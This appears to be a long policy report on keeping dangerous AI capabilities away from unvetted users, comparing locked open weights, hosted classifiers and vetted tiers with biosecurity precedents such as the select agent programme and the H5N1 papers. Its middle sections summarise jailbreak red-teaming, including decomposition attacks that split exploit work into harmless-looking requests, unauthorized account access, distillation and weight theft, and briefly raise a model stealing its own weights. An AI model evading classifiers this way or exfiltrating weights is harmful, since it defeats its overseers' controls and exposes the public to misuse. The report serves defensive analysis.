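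The third attack looked for traces of the key in the weights. A simple statistical detector could partly identify which components the key moves. Its F1 score, which combines the share of those components it found with the share of its guesses that were right, was about 54%. The detector didn't show how to pair the components, and the number of possible pairings is enormous, but El Feghali and colleagues warn that a stronger attack could use these traces to narrow the search.

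The researchers acknowledge other limits too. They tested only three attacks, while a determined group might try many more, and they offer no mathematical proof that the lock is secure. Their larger model has well under a hundredth as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b, and a bigger model might leak in ways that a small one doesn't. They also couldn't test a dangerous skill directly, because models of this size are too weak to have one.

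### If the key gets out

McGill-NLP, the university group behind the project, has published a series of these models with about 20 million to 650 million parameters. The model card for one of them, *TLM-70M*, explains that the key comes in the same download as the weights. Applying the key once switches to the keyed version, and applying it again switches back. Including the key is sensible for research models that hold nothing dangerous, and it shows how little a user needs to unlock the model.

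If the key to a dangerous capability leaked, it would unlock that capability in every downloaded copy of the model. The developer could publish a new model with a different key, but the old key would still work on the old copies. The new model would also be expensive, because pre-training, the first stage of training, prepares a model for one particular key and would have to be repeated.

The developer also can't withdraw access from one person. In the published design, all users at the same tier have the same key, and an approved user who breaks the rules can keep using it or give others copies of the unlocked model. By contrast, when Anthropic suspended Fable and Mythos in June, it could cut off every user because it held the weights. A provider that learns of a new jailbreak can add a classifier within weeks, but the lock on a public model has to withstand every method that anyone invents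 after its release.

### Locking a capability or deleting it

GRAM lets a developer delete a virology module before release, so the published model has no key to protect. Anyone who wants the capability has to retrain the model, as they would if the virology data had been filtered out of its training set. Tse and colleagues consider it uniquely durable to keep a capability out of a model from the beginning.

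The deleted module could leak, as an adapter could, but the developer can keep it on its own servers and offer it to vetted users as a hosted service. A thief would then have to break into those servers first. With a TLM, anyone who downloads the model already has the restricted weights and lacks only the small list of swaps needed to use the capability.

El Feghali and colleagues object that separate models and adapters are harder to run efficiently for many users. They also argue that withholding weights goes against the spirit of open science and stops outside researchers from studying them. The first objection has some force for a company with many tiers. The second is weaker, since a researcher without the key can inspect a TLM's weights but can't run the version with the restricted capability.

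A key seems better suited to material whose exposure would be harmful but tolerable, such as licensed data, which El Feghali and colleagues give as one possible use. For knowledge that could help somebody cause an epidemic, deletion is the safer choice on present evidence, because nobody can repair a broken lock on weights that are already public. The key's small size also offers little advantage here, because even the 1.9-gigabyte adapter would be easy to send to a few dozen approved laboratories.

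## How can a restricted capability leak?

A restricted capability can leak if the key to a downloadable model reaches the wrong person. With a hosted model, people may bypass the safeguards to get restricted answers, use an approved customer's account without permission, or train their own model on the answers. A customer who passed the checks may also turn out to be dishonest, or a thief may copy the weights. A provider's exposure to each risk depends on the design it has chosen.

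| Design | Jailbreak by an ordinary user | Stolen or misused approved access | Distillation | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hosted model with classifiers | Exposed | Exposed until the provider closes the account | Exposed through approved accounts, and through public ones if the classifiers fail | The public version's weights contain everything |
| Separate hosted model for vetted users | Little to extract | Exposed until the provider closes the account | Mainly through approved accounts | Only the restricted model's weights matter |
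| Hosted adapters or modules | Little to extract while the part is off | Exposed until the provider closes the account | Mainly through approved accounts | A thief needs the base model and the added part |
| Public weights with a key | A prompt can't apply the key | Exposed permanently | Approved users can collect answers without limit | Everyone has the weights, so a leaked key is enough |

The table's entries for separate models, adapters and modules are based on the assumption that little restricted knowledge remains in the public part. Recovery tests only partly support this assumption.

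### Answers obtained past the safeguards

Because Fable and Mythos share their weights, a good enough jailbreak of Fable would give anyone the capabilities that Mythos users get. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, which unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour instead of one narrow task. Before launching Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for finding one, and more than 1,000 hours of testing produced none. Outside firms it brought in also failed to find one for long tasks that the model carries out largely on its own. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

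The institute's partial success matters at least as much as the bounty's failure. A thousand hours is about six months of full-time work for one person, which a criminal group or a state could easily exceed. Anthropic thinks that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible. It aims to make them so slow and costly that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale.

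Another partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defences. Fable complied with none of them, even when the partner added any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. This is a fairly weak test, since a developer can train its classifiers on public techniques.

Anthropic published more detailed results for Fable 5.1 in September. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get exploits for publicly documented vulnerabilities. It never got a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. It reported 11 possible breaks, one of which Anthropic judged to be permitted work. The other ten were decomposition attacks, which split the task into requests that looked defensive or educational. Six produced no exploit, and the other four produced one only when a second, less capable model supplied the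 critical parts.

Anthropic's policy allows each of the requests in those ten sessions, so a classifier checking them one at a time had nothing to flag. The classifier did block requests that stated the goal. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have achieved similar results unaided, which would mean Fable 5.1 added little, but this is not a test result.

Two other firms had less success. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that could serve as a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker that produced no working exploits in 24 scenarios and got useful information from only two of 200 harmful or dual-use questions. Anthropic also ran its own automated attacker, which can make up to 400 calls to the model and backtrack when a classifier blocks it. In that test, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

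These results suggest that casual misuse of Fable is difficult. However, Anthropic contracted most of the testers. The tests also concerned cybersecurity, so they are weak evidence about the biology classifiers. A single good answer might matter more in biology.

### How serious a jailbreak is

The number of jailbreaks is not very informative, because many unblock only harmless work. Anthropic's classifiers block some routine work as a safety margin, so a user can get past one and still reach nothing dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classes every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as minor in this sense, including the bypass that led to the export controls. It adds that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and also considered them very strong.

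Outsiders may find such judgements hard to check. When a researcher claimed a jailbreak in June, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public, as Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek. Anthropic also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had got truly dangerous content past the safeguards, though the reliability of such a review depends on the quality of the conversation records.

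Anthropic and its Glasswing partners have drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for judging the severity of jailbreaks more consistently. Each level is several times as serious as the one below. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other factors.

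Anthropic has found no evidence of a jailbreak at the top level, critical, for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. In late September, it reported the same for Opus 5.5, whose cyber safeguards it considers about as robust as Fable 5.1's. These findings do not rule out jailbreaks one level down, which the scale still rates as high.

### Stolen, shared and resold accounts

Somebody who signs in as an approved user can use the restricted capability without a jailbreak. This works under every hosted design, including a separate model for vetted users, and it led to the best-documented leak of 2026.

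Some outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day in April when Anthropic announced it. According to Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Gain Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model* (2026), which cites Bloomberg, they belonged to a Discord group that looks for information about unreleased AI models. They got in through one of Anthropic's vendors. Fortune (2026) adds that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group also used information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup.

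The group used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its report later that month. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

Anthropic relied on a short list of approved organisations to keep Mythos Preview out of public hands, and this control failed at one of its suppliers. Luckily, the intruders seem to have been curious rather than malicious. How long they kept access suggests that monitoring hadn't caught them. The data retention Anthropic introduced in June should make a similar intrusion easier to trace, if somebody notices that an account shouldn't be there.

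Like suppliers, external evaluators can have unusual access. Anthropic has them test versions of its models that haven't been trained to decline harmful requests, so their credentials could be worth more to a thief than an ordinary Mythos account.

Ordinary customers' credentials get stolen too. In its September report on misuse, Anthropic (2026) describes a hacktivist, a hacker with a political cause, who used stolen API keys in a campaign against several victims. An API key is a secret code that identifies a customer's software to the provider and carries the customer's permissions. A thief with an unvetted customer's key gets the same filtered model that anyone can buy, but a thief with a key from a firm that has Red Team Access could ask for exploits. The hacktivist's case isn't evidence that anyone has stolen a vetted customer's key.

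People also share and resell access. In a joint advisory on distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) describe a grey market of intermediaries that get customers around American providers' geographic restrictions and safeguards. They also describe teams of developers sharing premium subscriptions that their employers bought in bulk. Some services between the user and the provider hide information about the user, so a provider that has vetted its direct customer still doesn't know who typed the question.

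Anthropic's user limits on its two higher cyber tiers and its rule on work for clients help here, but they mostly restrain careless customers. A customer who deliberately resells access won't report it, so the provider has to notice when one account's activity looks like that of many people.

### Approved users who misuse their access

A dishonest employee at an approved laboratory is hard to stop under any design, because their requests can look exactly like the work the laboratory was approved to do. Anthropic puts penetration testing and exploit development in a category called high-risk dual use, where an attack differs from legitimate work only in who does it and whether they have permission. Once a provider approves a customer for such work, its classifiers have to let these requests through. They can still block what the provider prohibits for everyone, such as ransomware.

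The contractor in the Mythos Preview case was almost an insider, since the contractor's legitimate access to a vendor's systems helped the group get in. But nobody had approved the contractor to use the model, so better vetting of customers wouldn't have prevented the group's access.

Narrow permissions, such as Anthropic's separate programmes for biology and cybersecurity, limit what an insider can take. A company that gives only five people access to the higher cyber tiers limits the insider risk from those tiers to those five.

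The refusals trained into a model are a weaker barrier. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify, and to cooperate with misuse. Anthropic also tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without its production safeguards. Of the models compared, it helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks most often and refused malicious requests least often. A model that gives professionals the benefit of the doubt also seems to be easier for dishonest professionals to misuse.

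The remaining safeguard is monitoring, in which a provider searches stored conversations for suspicious patterns, such as a vaccine laboratory's account that has stopped asking about vaccines. Providers can't do this for customers with zero data retention, and if a keyed model runs on the customer's own computers, the developer can't see any of the conversations.

### Distillation

Distillation differs from the other routes in scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax), which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic later attributed another 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. These came from more than 3,500 accounts and peaked at nearly 3 million a day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian,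 Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

Other American developers have the same problem. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory names those four Chinese companies along with StepFun and Z.AI. It reports that they have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The accusations come from a competitor and from agencies of a rival government, and the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the resulting models learned.

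It is less clear how much of a *restricted* capability leaks through distillation. If a distiller with public accounts asks Fable for exploits, the classifiers route the requests to an Opus model, so the distiller gets Opus's answers. To copy Fable's own ability to write exploits, the distiller would need a jailbreak that works thousands of times, or an approved account. Keeping a separate model for vetted users gives much the same protection, since distilling a public model that was never trained on virology would transfer little knowledge of it.

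General ability may still transfer, though. According to the agencies, some of the campaigns targeted reasoning, and a model that reasons better may also become better at restricted subjects without having seen a restricted answer. Anthropic's own models became skilled at predicting the behaviour of viral shells without specific training for it. Filters on individual subjects don't prevent this kind of transfer, which is presumably one reason Anthropic has a classifier for distillation itself.

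The copies are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. If a company publishes a copy's weights, neither that company nor the original developer can take the copy back.

A provider can limit distillation by capping queries, closing fraudulent accounts and sending suspicious requests to a weaker model. But distillers spread their requests over many accounts, cloud platforms and intermediaries, and switch to another route when a provider blocks one. Each platform's operator then sees only part of the campaign, so providers probably need to share what they find. With a keyed open-weight model, an approved user could distil the unlocked version on their own hardware, with no query limit or monitoring.

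### Stolen weights

The people who got into Mythos Preview could use the model, but by all accounts they never had its weights. With the weights, they could have kept the model, run it without classifiers and removed its trained refusals.

A disadvantage of using the same weights for Fable, the public version, and Mythos, the restricted one, is that a thief who copies Fable also gets Mythos. Every computer that serves Fable to the public therefore needs the security that Mythos requires. For testing, Anthropic also has a version of each model without safeguards, and a thief who stole that version would not have to remove them.

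A developer with a separate model for vetted users can keep that model on fewer machines, so theft of the public model matters much less. Adapters and modules can offer the same protection if the developer stores them apart from the public model. If the developer instead loads every module on every server and only switches some off, a thief who copies the public model from a server can take the restricted modules too.

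A company insider or the model itself could also steal the weights. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security among the measures that limit harm from its models during internal use by employees.

Running a stolen leading model takes a lot of specialised hardware. This rules out most individuals, but not states or large companies, which are also the most likely to be able to steal one.

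### How far the damage can be contained

A leaked answer can't be recalled, but the attacker has to come back to the provider for the next one, and the provider may have changed its classifiers in the meantime. Within weeks of the June bypass, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also flags more innocent coding requests. Anthropic has also set up a reward programme for reports of new jailbreaks and planned a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. These measures work well against attacks that need prolonged help from the model, such as breaking into a large network, but less well where a few answers are enough.

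A leaked credential lets an intruder use every capability its owner can, until someone notices. The provider can then end the leak in minutes by closing the account, and search any stored conversations to find out what the intruder learned. The damage therefore depends mostly on how long detection takes, which in the Mythos Preview case was longer than it should have been.

If someone steals a model's weights, the provider has no account to close and no record of use, so it may never learn what anyone does with them. The thief can copy the weights, retrain them and pass them on. The provider also can't reverse a leak through distillation, though the distilled model may have only part of the original's ability. The same is true of a leaked key to an open-weight model, which the provider can't revoke.

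Some leaks become less harmful over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have rated as severe if it got a model to find the flaw before any other tool could. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. Stolen model weights should also become somewhat less useful for cyberattacks as defenders get better models and fix the flaws the stolen model could find. Biology offers less of this protection because defenders have no quick equivalent of a software patch.

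## What do older regimes for controlled data and materials show?

AI companies have been vetting users for dangerous capabilities for only a year or two, which isn't long enough to tell how often their checks fail. Governments and research institutions have restricted dangerous microbes, genetic data and health records for much longer. They also had to decide what to withhold, who may have it and who checks the applicants, and some publish figures on the results.

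### Dangerous microbes and toxins

The US Federal Select Agent Program controls the possession, use and transfer of microbes and toxins, such as the anthrax bacterium and the African swine fever virus, that could pose a severe threat to people, animals or plants. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service run the programme jointly.

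A laboratory has to register, and everyone who will have access to the material has to pass a security risk assessment, in which the FBI checks them against criminal, immigration and other records. Approved scientists can use the material only at registered sites, which government inspectors visit. Anthropic's cyber programme has looser controls on individuals, because it approves an organisation and lets an administrator there decide which employees get access.

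The Federal Select Agent Program reported that in 2024 it had 230 registered organisations, just over a third of them academic, and 8,902 people with active risk assessments. It denied access to 18 people. Its inspectors carried out 196 inspections, and it suspended or revoked no registrations. Nobody reported a theft. Laboratories reported nine losses, but eight were record-keeping errors and the missing material in the ninth case was later found. They also reported 273 releases, none of which caused illness or spread outside the laboratory. In 2025, the program issued 164 final inspection reports, 88% of them within its target of 30 business days.

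This is a good record, but the small number of refusals is hard to interpret. Laboratories presumably don't put forward people who are likely to fail, and a search of government records only finds people who already have a record. The FBI concluded that a scientist who worked with anthrax at an army laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. He died before any trial. If the FBI was right, screening him out would have required predicting what a trusted employee would do later.

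The figure for thefts is also more informative than it would be for an AI model, because an inventory check can reveal a missing vial but not a copied file, whose original stays in place. Even so, someone could take a sample too small for anyone to notice the loss and grow a new culture from it.

### Human genetic data

The database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP) holds data that links people's genes to their traits and illnesses. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs it and restricts access to individual people's data, mainly to protect study participants' privacy.

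As NIH (2026) describes the process, a senior researcher applies, names any collaborators, explains the planned research and promises to keep the data secure. An official who can legally bind the researcher's institution has to approve the application before it goes to a data access committee of federal employees with relevant expertise. According to NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP*, graduate students and postdoctoral fellows can't apply themselves, but they can work on a project that an eligible researcher oversees.

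NIH approval to use controlled data lasts a year. Researchers must then apply for renewal or close the project, and either way they must report their publications and any security problems. NIH posts the names and institutions of people who request data on a public website, so that study participants can see who is using it and why. An AI provider could easily adopt yearly renewal. Publishing names would be riskier, because thieves could use a list of people with access to the most dangerous capabilities to choose which accounts to steal.

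NIH depends on institutions to protect the data their researchers download. It recently tightened its security standards, which now include 110 complex controls. Wake Forest CTSI's *Important Update on NIH Data Access and Security Compliance* (2025) announced that the university was temporarily pausing access to dbGaP and similar collections because it didn't yet meet the new standards. Security requirements can therefore shut out legitimate researchers for reasons unrelated to their trustworthiness.

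Waiting times have varied widely. In an older comment in NIH's *dbGaP Public Comments Data Submission Access Management*, a user wrote that several committees handled requests in one to three business days, while the cancer research committee was taking two months. The limit in its charter was 21 business days. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) adds that scientists have complained of decisions that seem arbitrary and are difficult or impossible to appeal. The paperwork is fairly light. A March 2026 notice in the Federal Register puts the total for everyone who submits or requests data at 9,784 hours a year, or about five full-time jobs.

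NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018) covers 38 cases between 2007 and July 2018. In one, an institution submitted the data of a participant who had withdrawn from the study, and 49 approved users downloaded it. NIH asked all 49 to destroy their copies and any analyses based on the data, and confirmed that they had.

Thirty-eight cases in eleven years is a small number, though it can include only the violations that somebody noticed. The case of the 49 users shows why it helps to know who has a copy. But the clean-up relied on cooperation, and a dishonest user could have kept the file.

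### Analysis without download

Some institutions avoid this problem by never handing over the data. In a trusted research environment, researchers send their code to a secure system that holds the data, and only results that pass a check can leave.

OpenSAFELY, which started in 2020, lets researchers analyze the health records of most people in England without seeing any individual patient's record. Researchers whose projects have approval from the National Health Service submit their analysis, and the system runs it and publicly logs every job. Staff check that the results don't reveal anything about individuals before the researchers can take them away.

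All of Us, an NIH programme that collects health and genetic data from volunteers across the United States, lets researchers work with individual records in an online workspace but not download them. A researcher's institution must sign an agreement with the programme, and the researcher must prove their identity and complete training. They can then start new projects without asking a committee each time, though the programme publishes a description of each one. This is closer to how AI companies vet accounts, because the check applies mainly to the person rather than to each project.

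Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who worked with Bloomfield and colleagues, said in a podcast interview (The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*) that researchers had received OpenSAFELY well but that many were unhappy with some of the systems governments had set up. This is an impression of the systems' convenience and is weak evidence of how often data escapes from them. The design prevents the easiest kind of leak, somebody passing on a whole downloaded dataset. Hosting an AI model protects its weights in much the same way.

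### Synthetic DNA

Laboratories often order custom DNA from commercial suppliers. Many suppliers compare each order with known dangerous sequences, verify the customer's identity, and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to order. If an order looks risky, an employee reviews it. Once the supplier has shipped the DNA, it has little control over what happens to it.

Unlike the others, this scheme has the supplier look at the customer and the content together, as Wybitul proposes for AI, and put even a good customer's next order through the same comparison. But private companies do the checking, so the public gets no annual count of refusals and mistakes like the one for select agents.

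Screening also works only if most suppliers do it, because a rejected customer can try a company that doesn't. In *Scaling Laws* in March 2026, Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield were still discussing the case for making screening mandatory. AI providers have the same problem, because some models answer biology questions that others refuse.

### The H5N1 papers

The closest precedent for withholding dangerous knowledge and restoring it for vetted people is a plan that failed. In 2011, teams led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers use ferrets as stand-ins for people.

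H5N1 doesn't pass easily between people, but it is often deadly. By February 2013, the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths. Public health officials wanted to know whether the virus could evolve to spread more easily, and which changes to look for in samples from birds. Knowing those changes might also have helped somebody make such a virus on purpose.

NIH had funded both teams, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, it learned about the dual-use results only when the teams submitted their papers to *Nature* and *Science*. The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review the manuscripts. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* reports that eight board members received them by courier on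 12 October 2011, with instructions to destroy them after the review.

For the first time, NSABB recommended publishing the conclusions of research, in this case on H5N1 avian influenza, without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The journals agreed to consider leaving out the details only if flu researchers and health officials around the world could get the full results some other way, according to NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Venues or Modes of Communication* (2012). The government promised to set up secure access for people with a legitimate need.

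Officials had no system for sharing the restricted details of two H5N1 flu papers with vetted researchers, and they never put one in place. They tried to devise one in a few months while the finished papers waited, but experts whom WHO brought together in February 2012 concluded that nobody could do so quickly. Agreeing to limit the papers' circulation had also made them subject to export controls, because the exemption for basic research covers only work that scientists share openly.

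Under the WHO's Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, countries share samples of flu viruses and in return get some of the benefits of the research. Some of those countries might have regarded restricting the results as a breach of this agreement and become less willing to send samples, which could have made it harder to spot the next pandemic.

At the end of March, the board met again to review revised versions of the papers. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, told NPR that officials had now ruled out a system for sharing with only some people, so the choice was between publishing everything and publishing nothing. GBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012), which includes the interview, calls this one big reason for what followed. In the board's own account, though, officials were still exploring the options.

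The board then reversed its advice. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some revision. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives mainly scientific reasons. The majority decided that the revised papers wouldn't immediately enable misuse, that the results might help with surveillance, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation. The minority thought Fouchier's paper would immediately and directly help someone who wanted to do harm.

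One of the six, Michael Osterholm, accused officials of choosing the agenda and speakers to produce a reversal. CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) quotes his complaint that the board had "just kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript." We can't tell how the vote would have gone if a secure system had been ready, because the board never ranked its reasons. But even after the board voted to publish, both sides agreed that such a system was critically needed.

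Both journals published the papers. No law had required them to wait, and the board's advice wasn't binding. *Nature*'s editors then said that in future they would not consider removing key details from a paper or limiting access to selected readers.

AI companies avoid the worst of these problems because they can build a vetted-access system before they release a model. Anthropic and OpenAI already have such systems, and neither needs a journal's consent to withhold something. The companies still have to decide how to handle access for foreign researchers, who included many of those with the greatest need in the H5N1 case. And one company's restraint achieves little if another releases a similar model to everyone, just as a journal that refused a paper couldn't have stopped the authors from publishing elsewhere.

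### Biosecurity Data Levels

Pannu observes that the law protects an individual patient's data carefully but does much less about data that could endanger everyone. Bloomfield and colleagues want to fill this gap by controlling certain virus data before AI developers can train on it. They propose sorting data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what a model could learn from it. The names imitate laboratory biosafety levels, but an experiment at biosafety level 3 doesn't necessarily produce BDL-3 data.

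| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Access | Main security measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below | Open | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Managed access | Access logs, download limits, alerts for unusual behaviour |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics choose hosts, survive outside them or escape detection | Accredited identity | Also hardware keys and hidden watermarks |
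| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of the intended use | Also a trusted research environment, decoy data and checks on typing patterns |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the natural forms | Pre-screening | Also facial recognition and monitoring across institutions |

Pannu guesses that about 99% of biological data would be BDL-0 and remain open, and that the controls at the highest level would affect a few dozen laboratories or fewer. These are guesses because nobody keeps a count of such datasets.

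A vaccine researcher could get a BDL-1 collection of virus sequences with little more than an account and some proof of being a legitimate scientist. For BDL-3 data, the researcher would have to explain the project, wait for approval and work inside a secure environment. If they trained a model on the most hazardous data there, they couldn't remove the model's weights, because a public model trained on restricted data would undo the restriction.

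Some of the proposed tools aren't ready. Watermarks are hard to preserve once somebody edits or synthesises a sequence, and recognising people by their typing takes months of observation. Bloomfield and colleagues also admit that it may be impossible to hide data from the people using it throughout a research project. Existing trusted research environments haven't had to support large AI training runs, and building ones that can would be expensive.

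The experience with dbGaP influenced the proposal by Bloomfield and colleagues, which would guarantee researchers a decision by a deadline and an appeal to a neutral body. It would also use clear technical rules in place of phrases such as "reasonably anticipated", which scientists can argue about for a long time. The rules would cover privately funded laboratories too, whereas many US research rules apply only to institutions that take government money.

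### Why the levels would cover only new data

The controls wouldn't apply to data that already exists. Much of it is public, and nobody can recall data once it is on the open web, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* explains. This is a serious limitation because public sequences were enough for Maiwald and colleagues to restore most of what filtering had removed from their protein models.

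Functional data, which links changes in a virus to changes in how it behaves, is the more valuable target for controls. Producing it takes expensive, skilled laboratory work, so there are few places to regulate, and most of the data at the higher levels comes from the United States. Controlling it early could also make it safer to publish biological models with open weights, since anyone who downloaded one would have less of the dangerous data to fine-tune it with.

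The argument depends on models needing functional data to acquire the worst capabilities. Leaving viral data out of Evo 2 and ESM3 weakened them on viruses, but the excluded data were sequences, not functional results. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that several models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will do. If larger models can infer the rest from public data, the top levels would protect much less, and the authors accept they would then have to revise the scheme.

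### The outbreak objection

A blog post titled *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) praises the proposal but doubts that it would have worked in early 2020. Scientists were then studying how changes in the coronavirus's spike protein affected the virus's ability to enter cells and evade antibodies. Vaccine developers were using this kind of research to choose candidates before WHO declared a pandemic in March, and the results might well have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4.

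Bloomfield and colleagues had anticipated the problem and proposed lifting the restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. In a related article in *Science*, they suggest that expert panels could grant such exceptions. The blog post replies that in January 2020 nobody knew how far the virus would spread, and a panel might not have met before the data were urgently needed. It asks for an exception that takes effect quickly and doesn't depend on a committee.

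The first genome sequence, which a Chinese researcher shared openly on 10 January 2020, would probably have been less of a problem, because a plain sequence belongs in BDL-1, where the delay should be short. But Pannu notes that the vaccine designers also relied on years of research on the earlier SARS virus, which had shown that the spike protein mattered. An exception for the outbreak virus might not cover restricted data on its relatives. Coronavirus specialists would probably have had access to that data already, but scientists joining from other fields would have had to apply during the emergency.

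### Where the comparison with AI fails

A dbGaP committee knows what is in a dataset and what the applicant plans to do with it. A company that gives a virologist access to an AI model has to approve them before it knows what they will ask or how the model will answer. OpenAI tries to copy the older approach by limiting its biology customers to the activities in their applications, but it then has to judge whether each new request belongs to the approved project. OpenSAFELY can have people check the results because researchers take out a limited number of tables and charts. A popular AI model produces too many answers for people to read, so providers have to leave most of the checking to classifiers.

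Models are much easier to copy than microbes. A thief who takes a vial still needs a laboratory and the skill to keep the culture alive, while stolen weights work as well as the originals on suitable hardware. Genetic data is just as easy to copy, so trusted research environments are a better guide for AI than downloads from dbGaP. None of these regimes resembles an open-weight model with a locked capability. The nearest equivalent would have been publishing the full H5N1 papers in encrypted form and sending approved scientists the key.

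The hardest difference to deal with is that a model can work out things nobody gave it. Anthropic's models, for example, became skilled at predicting the behaviour of viral shells without specific training. By contrast, deleting a patient's record from a database removes it completely, and a laboratory without anthrax can't produce any by reasoning about it. The Select Agent Program can work from a slowly changing list of microbes and toxins, but an AI developer has to test each new model to find out what to withhold, and may miss something.

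DNA screening could help when that happens, because someone who gets a dangerous design from a model would usually still need to buy the DNA. Screening works the same way whether the design came from a jailbreak, a stolen account or a textbook. However, comparing orders with known dangerous sequences may miss a new design that doesn't resemble any of them. Checking the customer would then matter more, since a supplier can ask who is ordering and why even when it doesn't recognise the sequence.

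## Who should qualify, and how can applicants be checked?

An AI provider that offers restricted capabilities has to ask its customers much the same questions as a DNA supplier does. Vetting usually ends in a single yes or no, but it covers at least four separate questions: whether the applicant is who they claim to be, whether they belong to a credible institution, whether they need this particular capability, and whether they can keep it secure.

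An applicant may have good credentials, a legitimate need or secure practices without having all three. A vaccine researcher may have a passport, a university post and a good reason to ask about viral surface proteins, but share one password with the whole laboratory. A literature professor at the same university has equally good credentials but no need for virology. An independent security researcher may need to write exploits and handle them carefully, but have no employer to confirm either. In April, a security failure let outsiders reach Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor.

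The provider most wants to know whether the applicant means harm, but none of the four questions covers this. Nobody can check intent directly, so providers look for signs that usually go with good intentions, such as a job in the field.

### Matching checks to risk

In January, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, published *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026). This detailed proposal sorts specialised biological tools into four risk levels and matches each level to checks on users. Carter and Butchello interviewed 15 experts about a draft and studied six schemes that developers and funders were running or considering.

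A tool's risk level depends mainly on how much it could help someone with a harmful task, such as making a toxin more potent or a virus more stable. The level rises if the developers trained the tool on new experimental data, if it can produce working designs unlike anything in nature, or if it works across many kinds of organism.

The checks also depend on the form of access. Carter and Butchello let the provider of a hosted tool apply the checks for the next level down, because the provider can monitor the tool.

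| Risk level | Example | Who may use a hosted version | Who may have a full copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2 (low) | A general protein or genome model without experimental validation | Everyone | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 3 (medium) | Designs gene-therapy viruses that evade existing immunity | Identifiable, legitimate users | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |
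| 4 (high) | Trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new experiments on their variants | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires it |

To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user needs a working email address or phone number and a link to an institution or group with an interest in such tools. An institutional email address can establish that link. If users must also show a reason for wanting access, the provider should call them or check a government identity document, and look for publications, conference talks or other evidence that they work in science. To verify a specific project, the provider should look at grant documents or ask a colleague of the user who knows the plans.

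These checks are fairly light. When somebody orders DNA that resembles part of a pathogen, suppliers often ask for proof that the institution is legitimate and for a biosafety officer's signature, which the framework doesn't require even at level 4. The difference is partly justified, because a digital design isn't yet a molecule. But under the framework, a provider never has to confirm a specific project before giving someone hosted access, however dangerous the tool. The framework therefore relies heavily on monitoring, and Carter and Butchello admit that many methods for monitoring biological tools are underdeveloped.

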